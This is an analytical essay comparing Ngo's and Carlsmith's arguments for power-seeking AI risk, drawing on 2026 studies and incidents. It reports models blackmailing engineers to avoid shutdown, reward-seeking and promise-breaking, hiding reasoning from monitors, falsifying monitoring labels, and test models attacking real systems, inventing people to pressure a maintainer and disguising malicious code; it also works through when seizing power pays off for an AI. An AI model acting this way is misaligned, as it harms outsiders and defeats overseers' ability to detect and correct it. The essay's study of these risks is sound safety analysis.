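Shen and colleagues also tested teams on work closer to an executive's. They set up AI consultancies in which agents with different roles emailed each other and produced a proposal for a client, such as a regional bank that wanted higher profits. They based the ten scenarios on cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies. On average across these scenarios and two software tasks, teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused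 more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed the refusals. When one agent in a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on.

A company that looked only at the business scores would choose the team, so the result seems to support an incentive to build collectives. But in the software tasks, no program could fully meet both the business and safety goals the researchers chose, so a team could score higher on one by giving up more of the other, without being more capable.

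Ngo expects copies of one agent to understand each other well and largely share goals, so examining the original might be enough to predict how goal-directed a group consisting only of its copies will be. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by running every agent in a team on the same Claude model, though in different roles.

In one task, either a single agent or a manager with eight coders wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and at least 27 of them had to be treated, at $4,000 each. Even if everyone else was discharged at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

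The teams mostly gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. But when Srinivasan and colleagues asked for a program to recommend news articles while limiting misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap of the five they tested, at 3 points. Examining the single agent would not have shown whether to expect a large gap or a small one.

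The sepsis teams often failed because nobody took responsibility for the whole program. Coders kept to their own parts, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished product, notice that it would miss sick patients, or try to fix it. Once Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the average gap between teams and single agents across models fell from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

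In Ngo's terms, the teams lacked coherence, at least in pursuing safety. Both authors would worry most about a different problem, a collective that plans better than any of its members. The experiments also do not test Carlsmith's toy example, because each team member, unlike his four programs, was a general model that could plan for itself.

These results bear on how much modular design can improve safety. Adding a group chat or having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the safety gap between a team and a single agent. The most effective change was giving one coder authority over the safety of the whole system and having the manager write a safety specification for everyone, which made the team act more like a single agent. Carlsmith suggests that splitting an AI executive into parts would let people oversee some of them. On this evidence, those people would need to watch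 the whole system and have the power to change it, because someone who checked only one part could miss a harm that a single agent would have caught.

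## A power grid that favours one town: misalignment and power-seeking

Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers intend it to supply towns A and B, but its objectives are flawed, and in certain storms it sends electricity only to town A. That could do serious harm in town B, but Carlsmith doesn't see it as a threat to humanity's future, because the AI does nothing to gain or keep power over people. It doesn't hack into other computers to work out how to serve town A better, and it doesn't resist when engineers come to remove it.

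The controller has the kind of goal Ngo's premise 3 describes, one that leads to outcomes people don't want. It is far too limited to satisfy his first two premises, but a superintelligent version could favour one half of a continent over the other for a century. Under Carlsmith's premise 3, by contrast, the controller counts as safe. If developers could easily build APS systems with faults like the controller's and nothing worse, Carlsmith's premise 3 would be false, but Ngo's could still be true.

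### Four grid controllers

For Carlsmith, misaligned behaviour stems from a system's objectives and is usually competent. He compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. He admits he has no rigorous way to tell faulty objectives from other faults.

Practical PS-alignment rules out misaligned power-seeking only on the inputs a system will in fact receive, while full PS-alignment rules it out on any physically possible input. Input here means information that arrives through the intended channels. Tampering with the system's internals doesn't count, just as a soldier can be loyal even if brain surgery could make him disloyal. Without "PS", either term covers misaligned behaviour of every kind.

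| What the controller does | Misaligned behaviour? | Fully PS-aligned? | Practically PS-aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudges a storm and cuts off town B by mistake, but would never seek power | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cuts off town B because of its objectives, but would never seek power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would hack other computers to help town A, but only in a storm so extreme that it never comes | Only in that storm | No | Yes |
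| Hacks other computers in an ordinary winter storm | Yes | No | No |

Practical PS-alignment depends on a system's surroundings as well as its design. The third controller might be safe inland and dangerous on a stormy coast. Operators can therefore improve safety by limiting what a system can do, much as a company pays a contractor without giving him access to its bank account. These limits stop working if the system becomes capable enough to get around them, as a contractor could by hacking into the account. Carlsmith wants to avoid power-seeking in practice, but he considers it a red flag if there are any possible circumstances in which a system would seize power.

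### A prediction and a comparison

In their third premises, Ngo predicts what goals AIs will have, while Carlsmith compares how hard two kinds of system are to build. If a safe system costs ten times as much as a tempting but dangerous one, and every developer pays the extra, Carlsmith's premise is true. But the AIs may then have goals people are happy with, which would make Ngo's false. If the safe system costs only slightly more, but careless developers don't bother to build it, Ngo's premise could be true and Carlsmith's false.

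Carlsmith's comparison can also fail if dangerous systems are hard to disguise. If routine tests expose most power-seeking, developers will struggle to build a dangerous system that anyone would want to use, however hard it is to build a safe one. Carlsmith gives the premise a 40 percent probability. He expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult but finds the difficulty of practical PS-alignment much harder to judge. He thinks training strongly against observable power-seeking might help a lot. He is also unsure how often systems will pretend to be safer than they are, since a system would have to care about being deployed and escape detection by people looking for such deception.

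In 2022 Ngo restated his position in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, writing that AGIs will probably, by default, pursue goals undesirable to us. He cited his own 2020 work and Carlsmith's report as earlier explorations of this claim. Carlsmith does discuss at length why an AI's objectives might go wrong, but his premise 3 is about misaligned power-seeking, so it doesn't cover the grid controller, which pursues an undesirable goal without seeking power.

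### How a bad goal could lead to power-seeking

Instrumental convergence is supposed to close that gap. Carlsmith's version is a hypothesis about APS systems that are less than fully aligned and whose misaligned behaviour involves strategic planning. By default, he says, we should expect them to be less than fully PS-aligned too. Applied to a more sophisticated grid controller, the reasoning goes as follows:

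1. The controller plans in pursuit of an objective its designers didn't intend, which is to keep town A supplied at town B's expense.
2. More power would help. Extra computers would improve its forecasts, neighbouring power stations would give it more electricity to send, and staying in charge would stop engineers from installing a fairer controller.
3. Its model of the world is good enough for it to recognise all this.
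4. It chooses plans by how well they serve its objective, so it will tend to choose ones that gain or keep power unless something counts against them.

"Convergence" means that step 2 works for many different objectives. Money, computing power and continued existence are useful for almost anything. Carlsmith gives a small example from OpenAI, which trained AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulation. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, but they learned to seize the blocks and ramps and lock them in place.

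The hypothesis is only about *full* PS-alignment. It implies that the controller would seek power in some possible situation, but not that it will ever encounter that situation. Carlsmith can therefore be sympathetic to instrumental convergence and still give his premise 3 less than even odds.

Ngo introduces instrumental convergence earlier, in his account of agency. In *AGI safety from first principles*, he applies it only to agents whose goals are large enough in scale to benefit from power, and which pursue power even when that leads to extreme outcomes. A superintelligence that followed fixed rules of conduct, or had the goal of remaining subordinate to humans, might never seek influence. Ngo also considers AIs that value power for its own sake, whose power-seeking wouldn't depend on instrumental convergence. Carlsmith mentions this possibility but focuses on power as a means.

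Ngo and Carlsmith also connect power and misalignment differently. Ngo's basic worry is that AIs will gain too much power and then use it in ways people don't endorse, so misaligned goals matter largely because of what the AIs do once they have power. For Carlsmith, problematic objectives lead an AI to seek power in unintended ways. Instrumental convergence therefore helps to support Ngo's premise 4, with premise 2 supplying the right kind of agent. In Carlsmith's argument, it supports premises 3 and 4.

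### Are intelligent agents power-hungry?

Many people can plan and understand how the world works but show little interest in power. Carlsmith replies that their circumstances hold them back, since their rivals are about as capable as they are, the law constrains them, and they have ethical commitments. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, even though few devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company.

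Other critics say that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and that AIs won't share that history. Carlsmith answers that his argument rests on the usefulness of power, whatever made humans want it. Ngo takes the objection more seriously. Because evolution gave people a direct drive towards power, he finds it hard to tell how much of their power-seeking comes from reasoning about its usefulness. He also notes that humanity's conquest of the world required only that many individuals each extend their influence a little, not that anyone plan over centuries.

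Carlsmith thinks a better objection is that developers, unlike evolution, will be trying to prevent power-seeking, so training might produce a controller that plans carefully on town A's behalf but never considers seizing anything. He says this would be "great news", but it strikes him as "a delicate dance", because the controller would have to keep overlooking useful moves that it understood the world well enough to see. People rarely consider murder, but he thinks this is because murder rarely serves their aims. He says this part of his argument is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

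The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more detailed criticism. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The argument for catastrophe needs the last claim, and Thorstad thinks the argument's defenders haven't established that claim. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He thinks formal theorems about power-seeking fall short in the same way.

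On this view, a dangerous AI would have to place far too little weight on human disempowerment, or care about something else so much that it outweighed everything people stood to lose. Misalignment in Ngo's broad sense isn't enough, since it would include an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Thorstad doubts that training errors will be severe enough to produce a dangerous AI, since many of the known examples involve very simple systems. He also told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

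The GPT-4o example is weak evidence because a good answer in a chat window shows only that the model understands what people want. Carlsmith pointed out in 2021 that capable AIs will probably have this understanding whether or not they are aligned, and that the hard part is getting them to pursue what people want for its own sake. Thorstad's point about competing values is much stronger, and Carlsmith had already conceded part of it.

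### When seizing power is worth it

In his February 2025 essay, Carlsmith says he left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. An AI may have some incentive to seek power and still prefer to do something else. He now compares the AI's best plan for seizing power, which he calls its best "rogue" option, with its best alternative. The comparison depends on how content the AI is with the alternative, how much it values the power, how much it dislikes the steps needed to gain that power, and how much it dislikes trying and failing.

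Some invented numbers for the grid show how this works. Suppose the controller cares only about how many storms in every 100 leave town A with electricity. If it behaves, the number is 95. If it takes over neighbouring power stations, the number is 99. If it tries and fails, engineers replace it with a fair controller, and the number falls to 50. With a probability *p* of success, the attempt is worthwhile when

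99*p* + 50(1 − *p*) > 95

which requires *p* to be above about 92 percent. If the controller also disliked hacking as much as it disliked losing town A's supply in five storms, even certain success wouldn't be worth it, since 99 minus 5 is less than 95.

There are many ways to keep a flawed AI from seizing power. Carlsmith divides them into controlling its motivations and controlling its options, and thinks the field has focused too much on extreme versions of each. Societies use both to prevent crime, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with.

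These protections weaken as the AI becomes more powerful. If success is almost certain, the consequences of failure hardly matter. If there are many routes to power, an AI that dislikes hacking can look for one without it. Four extra storms in 100 would then be reason enough to seek power. This partly answers Thorstad, because an AI that could take over the world very easily would need only a slight overall preference for doing so. But he could reply that an AI with any reasonable concern for people wouldn't have that preference.

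Carlsmith thinks the case is much less clear for AIs that can't take over easily. This matters more for his six-premise argument than for Ngo's, because Ngo assumes superintelligence from premise 1 onwards. Many systems above Carlsmith's low threshold would face a real risk of failure if they tried to take over.

### Why an AI's goals might go wrong

Ngo and Carlsmith both expect imperfect proxies to cause problems. Developers often can't measure what they want, so they train a system on a proxy that usually goes along with it. Carlsmith describes an AI that was supposed to finish a boat race but was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course, so it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks. Similarly, a grid company might reward its controller for keeping complaints down. If storms tend to knock out town B's phone lines, only town A can complain, and the controller learns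 to favour town A.

Human judgement of an AI's behaviour is a better guide than a count of complaints. But Carlsmith, drawing on Ngo, says such judgement would have to work without requiring an impossible amount of supervision, cover behaviour that people can't directly understand, and give the AI no incentive to mislead the people judging it.

Even a perfect measure wouldn't solve the whole problem, because training selects systems for how they behave and gives developers little direct control over what the systems pursue. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI trained to find the exit of a maze. If a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, the AI may learn to look for green arrows, and would then follow one to the wrong place in a new maze. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people want things like sex and status, and use birth control. Ngo describes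 this gap as one between a system's design objective and its own goals.

A strategically aware AI could have almost any goal and still behave well in training, because doing so leads to deployment and more influence. Good behaviour would then be poor evidence of good goals. Carlsmith cites a simulated-evolution experiment in which a researcher tested each mutant organism in isolation and deleted those that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. Carlsmith also allows for a better outcome, in which the best-scoring systems care about the training criteria for their own sake.

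### Evidence from 2026

The maze problem has a counterpart in language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for models that pursue their grader's approval over what users or developers want. The grader is the automated process that scores the models' answers. The two aims produce identical behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what models believed about the grader.

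The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers didn't put the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised that it was being tested.

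They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 between the two versions. The team's blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports a similar pattern in a test that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

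This supports Ngo's premise 3, at least for models without safety training, because more training made the model's behaviour depend more on the grader and less on its developers' wishes. But breaking a promise to finish some code is closer to favouring town A than to seizing the grid. A model might want approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The experiment can't distinguish the two.

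Reward-seeking bears on Carlsmith's premise 3 mainly through testing. A model that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward may pass safety tests as easily as an aligned one, which would make attractive but unsafe systems easier to build.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging about what safety training can do. It describes an attempt to fix behaviour that does count as power-seeking for Carlsmith. In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers largely attribute this to gaps in the models' safety training, which was almost entirely ordinary chat and didn't carry over to situations where the models could act. This is another reason to doubt that GPT-4o's answer about tumours tells us much about what it would do.

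Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations cut its rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 percent. Kutasov and colleagues matched the 1 percent result with a twenty-eighth of the data by training the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own.

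The advice was very unlike the test, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to other situations. This model also did best on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on situations like the test could lower the test score without reducing misalignment on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

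These results are evidence against the most pessimistic views of Carlsmith's premise 3, since a method that took fairly little effort sharply reduced one kind of power-seeking. They don't show how the effort required will compare for much more capable systems, and a model that had only learned what its graders like might also do well on the audits.

AI may do some of the work itself, which Carlsmith thought would plausibly be necessary as AI development became more automated. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports on AI agents that worked on ten alignment failures. The company calls the results "early positive signals", but it didn't test whether the gains would persist after extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

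Leading models still showed misaligned behaviour in July 2026, when Anthropic published case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud, coaching whistleblowers and falsifying labels used to monitor AI. Assisting fraud, like the grid controller's fault, is harmful but not in itself a bid for power by the AI. Falsifying the monitoring labels is closer to what worries Carlsmith, because it makes power-seeking by an AI harder for people to notice.

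## Captive chimpanzees that can cure disease: the incentive to deploy

Even if misaligned AI is much easier to build than aligned AI, people may refuse to use it. Carlsmith points out that if engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, we would expect people to avoid flying rather than crash constantly. To explain why AI might be different, he imagines captive chimpanzees that can cure disease.

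Scientists have engineered these chimpanzees to be much smarter than people. They keep the animals in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for low-stakes intellectual work. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, cancer cures and strategies for winning elections or wars, and will do so for the right rewards. But they don't care about helping people for its own sake, and in some circumstances they would seize power to get more food and entertainment.

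Then a pandemic breaks out, and everyone knows that the chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine. Carlsmith thinks people would find it harder and harder to leave them alone, even if they knew the risks. Candidates who refused to use them would lose Senate races, and companies and armies that refused would fall behind their rivals. The chimpanzees might cooperate sincerely at first. But as people gave them more work around the world, some would get chances to take power that they never had in the laboratory.

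The story has no safer alternative. If a laboratory could offer equally clever, loyal chimpanzees for slightly more money, most users would presumably choose those. This is why Carlsmith's premise 3 compares how hard it is to build safe systems with how hard it is to build unsafe ones that are still tempting to deploy.

### Beliefs, benefits and costs

In Carlsmith's simple model of the decision, a company or government has an AI that will seek power if deployed, though the people in charge may not know this. They can deploy it, test it further, retrain it or scrap it. Their choice depends on how likely they think it is to be aligned, and on what they expect to gain or lose in each case.

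Developers' beliefs about whether a system is aligned depend on how hard they have looked for problems, how good their tests are, how closely the real world will resemble those tests, and their past experience of alignment failures. The benefits of deploying include profit, power, prestige, cures for diseases and the thrill of discovery, as well as keeping up with a competitor or stopping one from deploying first. Some of these benefits don't require an aligned system. For example, a company could profit for a year from an AI that started seeking power in the second year.

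But unreliable products sell badly, and regulators, courts and the public may punish a company that causes harm. Carlsmith cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners, which cost about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. The people in charge may also care about strangers, or fear for themselves and their families, just as everyone who works on a doomsday virus has a strong reason to keep it in the laboratory.

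Some invented numbers show how the parts fit together. Suppose a company expects to make $100 billion from an aligned system. From a misaligned one it expects $40 billion in early sales, followed by $200 billion in fines, lawsuits and lost orders, for a net loss of $160 billion. If *p* is the probability it assigns to misalignment, deploying the system beats scrapping it when

100(1 − *p*) − 160*p* > 0

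which is true when *p* is below about 38 percent.

### Why the decision might go wrong

The company in this example ignores harm to everyone else. If a failure would also do $10 trillion of damage to the rest of the world, someone who counted that damage alongside the company's profits and losses would deploy only if *p* was below about 1 percent. If *p* is between 1 and 38 percent, the company has reason to deploy even though doing so is a bad gamble for the world as a whole.

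Carlsmith compares this with carbon emissions, which mostly harm people other than the emitter. Importantly, he notes, a serious AI failure differs in that it could quickly hurt the people who caused it. But a single deployment may add little to the total risk, so each company can reasonably feel safe while the risks add up. If fifty companies each took an independent 2 percent chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one would be about 64 percent.

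Competition makes waiting more expensive. If a rival would take $50 billion of the company's business while it ran more tests, deploying immediately would beat waiting at any *p* below about 58 percent, assuming the tests led it to scrap the system. The rival can reason the same way, so each company's haste pressures the other to hurry. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as inevitable. Drug companies also gain from being first to market, and they haven't raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, liability and market forces stop them.

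The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be overconfident, reckless or beyond the reach of regulators. Developers who spend less on alignment can also spend more on making their systems capable, so the least careful developers could end up with the most powerful AI. But Carlsmith adds that responsible developers may have other advantages, such as more money and talent.

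Many bad systems won't be deployed, because nobody will want them. Few people would buy a house-cleaning robot that killed cats, and a chimpanzee that attacked every scientist would never be allowed to design a vaccine. Even careless developers will probably test an AI extensively before they deploy it. The systems that pass will be good at following instructions and understanding what people want, which makes them tempting to use. But the tests cover only what a system does before deployment, and it may face very different situations afterwards.

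An AI with long-term objectives might also pass the tests by deceiving people, since deployment would give it more influence. It could appeal to developers' concern that they are treating it unethically, whether or not they are. In the example above, successful deception would lower the company's estimate of *p* without making the system any safer.

Carlsmith expects the first systems that try deception to be weaker ones that do it badly, as children do. But learning to spot a child's lies doesn't prepare someone to spot a much cleverer adult's. A deceptive AI would also have reason to make researchers think they had solved the problem of deception.

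In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026), Mills cited sources who said researchers had seen the companies' most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or give a misleading "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. This would make an AI's written reasoning much less useful for deciding whether to deploy it, but it isn't evidence that the models were trying to get deployed.

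Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, discusses the possibility of a model behaving well for months after its public release because it can't risk getting caught. The company thought it very unlikely that Claude Opus 4.6 (the previous model) or any weaker model would do this without some earlier sign. It put less weight on its experience with past models when judging Mythos Preview because the jump in capability was larger than in previous releases.

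Carlsmith's premise 3 doesn't require deception. An AI could be sincere during testing and seek power only when deployment gave it a new opportunity. Developers could also know about the danger and deploy the AI anyway.

### Deployment in the two arguments

Three of Carlsmith's six premises involve deployment. Premise 2, as first worded, refers to strong incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems. Premise 3 requires that unsafe systems be "at least superficially attractive to deploy". Premise 4 requires that people deploy some of them and that those systems then seek power with serious consequences.

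This makes it easy to count the same consideration twice. Carlsmith says that regulation and the fear of harm make risky systems less attractive, which counts against premise 3. He also says that they give people strong reasons to prevent trillion-dollar failures, which counts against premise 4. A reader who trusts regulators has to decide how much of the regulators' effect is already counted in premise 3. If premise 3 is true, regulation has not been enough to make the unsafe systems unattractive.

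Ngo discusses deployment in *AGI safety from first principles* as one of four factors that affect whether people stay in control. The discussion is part of his defense of premise 4, though none of his premises mentions deployment. He imagines a modern human dropped into the Stone Age with only modern knowledge. That person probably couldn't take over the world, because they could be in only one place at a time, couldn't send messages quickly and would have little infrastructure.

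A superintelligent AI with internet access would be much less limited. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so once it is trained, running extra copies takes relatively little. Ngo thinks a misaligned superintelligence could buy or hack enough hardware to make thousands of copies of itself.

Developers could instead run AIs on secure hardware and allow them only certain approved actions, such as answering questions. Ngo thinks this "constrained deployment" would be significantly safer but less likely in a competitive market. Judging by trends in 2020, he found it more plausible that almost everyone would have an AGI assistant on their phone. Given the failure of governments and companies to deal with global warming, he doesn't expect them to coordinate well enough by default to prevent this. He also expects strong short-term incentives to ignore the lack of safety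 guarantees. One reader thought even this was too optimistic, because people would be in active conflict and remove constraints from AIs to gain an advantage.

Ngo and Carlsmith agree about much of this, but they count the same precautions under different premises. Suppose the chimpanzees never get a chance to seize power because the laboratory has strong locks, no telephone and plenty of food. Carlsmith would call them practically PS-aligned, because he judges this by how they behave in the situations they actually face. Ngo would still call them misaligned, because their goals conflict with ours. He would count the locks under premise 4, which is about whether people keep control.

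If such locks worked on every AI, took little effort to add and barely slowed AIs down, Carlsmith's premise 3 and Ngo's premise 4 would both be false, while Ngo's premise 3 could still be true. If they worked but made AIs too slow to compete, Carlsmith could count that slowdown as part of the difficulty of building safe systems. Ngo's premise 4 therefore overlaps with Carlsmith's premise 3, as well as with his premises 4 and 5.

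| Development | Six-premise argument | Four-premise argument |
|---|---|---|
| People badly want AI that can plan | Supports C2 | Supports N2 |
| A dangerous AI seems good enough to use | Supports C3 | Helps support N4 |
| Somebody deploys it and it seeks power on a large scale | Supports C4 | Helps support N4 |
| Operators limit it so well that it never gets the chance | Counts against C3 | Counts against N4 |

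### Releasing Claude Mythos and its successors

The leading models of 2026 may not be APS systems, but decisions about them show some of the same pressures. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the general public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, gives the model's skill at hacking as the main reason. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, including organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, described the purpose as giving the software industry time to prepare.

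Anthropic chose to hold back its most capable model even though its own safety policy didn't require the restriction. But it was mainly worried about what people would do with the model. A loyal chimpanzee that picks locks for anyone who asks poses a different danger from one that wants to escape. The decision is therefore better evidence of how much revenue a company will give up to prevent harm than of how it would treat a useful model that it suspected of seeking power.

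The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that policymakers should consider both how people might misuse the model and what it might do with a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits. The institute highlights Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview was both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because a very capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

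On 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. Its safeguards sent high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to the unofficial site mythos.one. Trusted partners could use Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions in some areas. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 was slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview and still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. So Anthropic relied on new protection against misuse to release a similar model, rather than waiting for better alignment.

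Redirecting requests controls which inputs a model receives, which Carlsmith thinks can contribute to practical PS-alignment. But these safeguards looked for requests whose answers people could use to cause harm. They would help against power-seeking only if the same requests also led the model to seek power, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

OpenAI followed a similar course with its model Astra. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company had slowed the release over potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that by 1 September it was planning a broad release, with the most powerful cyber capabilities initially limited to trusted testers. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time. These cases fit Ngo's prediction that tightly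 constrained deployment tends to lose out in a competitive market, although both kept some restrictions.

The people making these decisions give reasons much like those in the chimpanzee story. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote about his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. A researcher who had resigned from Anthropic said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026).

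Refusing to supply a customer may also achieve little if another company supplies them instead. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude in a dispute with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, and said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns.

Competition can also push companies toward safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that the race to the bottom is real, but also describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's safety practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.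 He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the April restriction supports his claim, as does the November training delay reported by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

### Does internal use count as deployment?

By November, some people at Anthropic and OpenAI were considering a stricter limit. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be safely released. One proposal was to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

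Carlsmith considers an AI deployed when it has left testing and gained real-world influence. These usually happen together, but a model that stays inside an AI company and does much of the company's work clearly meets only the second condition.

Anthropic's employees began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, before the model was announced and after a 24-hour alignment review. Anthropic says this was its first such review before widespread internal use, and that it wanted some assurance that the model wouldn't damage the company's systems. It later described the model as "widely deployed within Anthropic" for research, security and training other models, sometimes without frequent human involvement. The model couldn't manage access permissions, but it had the opportunity to do most of the harmful things the company was assessing, which included planting weaknesses in code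 to help future misaligned models and corrupting future models' training data.

Anthropic may never release another of its models, "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company was using it heavily for coding, data generation and work as an agent. As of May, Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*.

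On balance, use on this scale should count as deployment. Carlsmith distinguishes deployment from testing because developers generally have more control over a system during testing, and it can do less harm. That doesn't describe an agent that writes a company's software and helps train its next model. He also says deployment can be gradual and can include an AI's influence through people who follow its instructions. The main counterargument is that he compares deployment to a product launch, and Model 2 hasn't had one. An AI in a sealed test environment wouldn't count as deployed unless it broke out, which would be unintentional deployment.

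If internal use counts as deployment, a rule against public release wouldn't by itself make Carlsmith's premise 4 false. It would reduce the number of users and the variety of situations the model encountered. It would also weaken some of the pressures on the company to keep the model safe, because the company would have no outside customers to lose, and journalists and regulators would see less of what the model did. But the company would be more likely to suffer the first damage itself, which would give it a reason to be careful.

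Keeping a model internal would count as constrained deployment, as Ngo describes it, only if the company also limited what the model could do. He thinks the most realistic aim is to have aligned AIs by the time AI is much better than people at safety research, and then use those AIs' research to build their successors. Developers could do that work without releasing anything to the public, so a misaligned model kept for internal research could still undermine it.

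## Models that entered real systems during tests: warning shots

Carlsmith expects that if AI power-seeking is a real problem, people will first see it in comparatively weak systems and stop it. He calls these episodes warning shots. In the summer of 2026, AI developers and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) disclosed several possible examples, in which models taking cybersecurity tests had attacked real companies and people.

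### What the models did

Testers often measure a model's hacking skill by asking it to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations. It disclosed a fourth in September. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected.

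Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed this was part of the exercise because the company shared its name with the fictional target. An unreleased research model concluded it was inside a replica of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

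The UK incident took place between 25 and 28 July. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models, and in 10 of them a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions, Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

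In all these tests, the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

### Did the models think it was a simulation?

Anthropic first said that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs.

Its researchers later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1 percent of its steps.

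The researchers also restarted the model partway through the incident and gave it stronger signs that the network was real. When they did this just before it committed to the attack, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. But it still took out-of-bounds actions in about 45 percent of runs, about as often as before. It abandoned its original plan only when a line of text stated outright that the machine was on the public internet.

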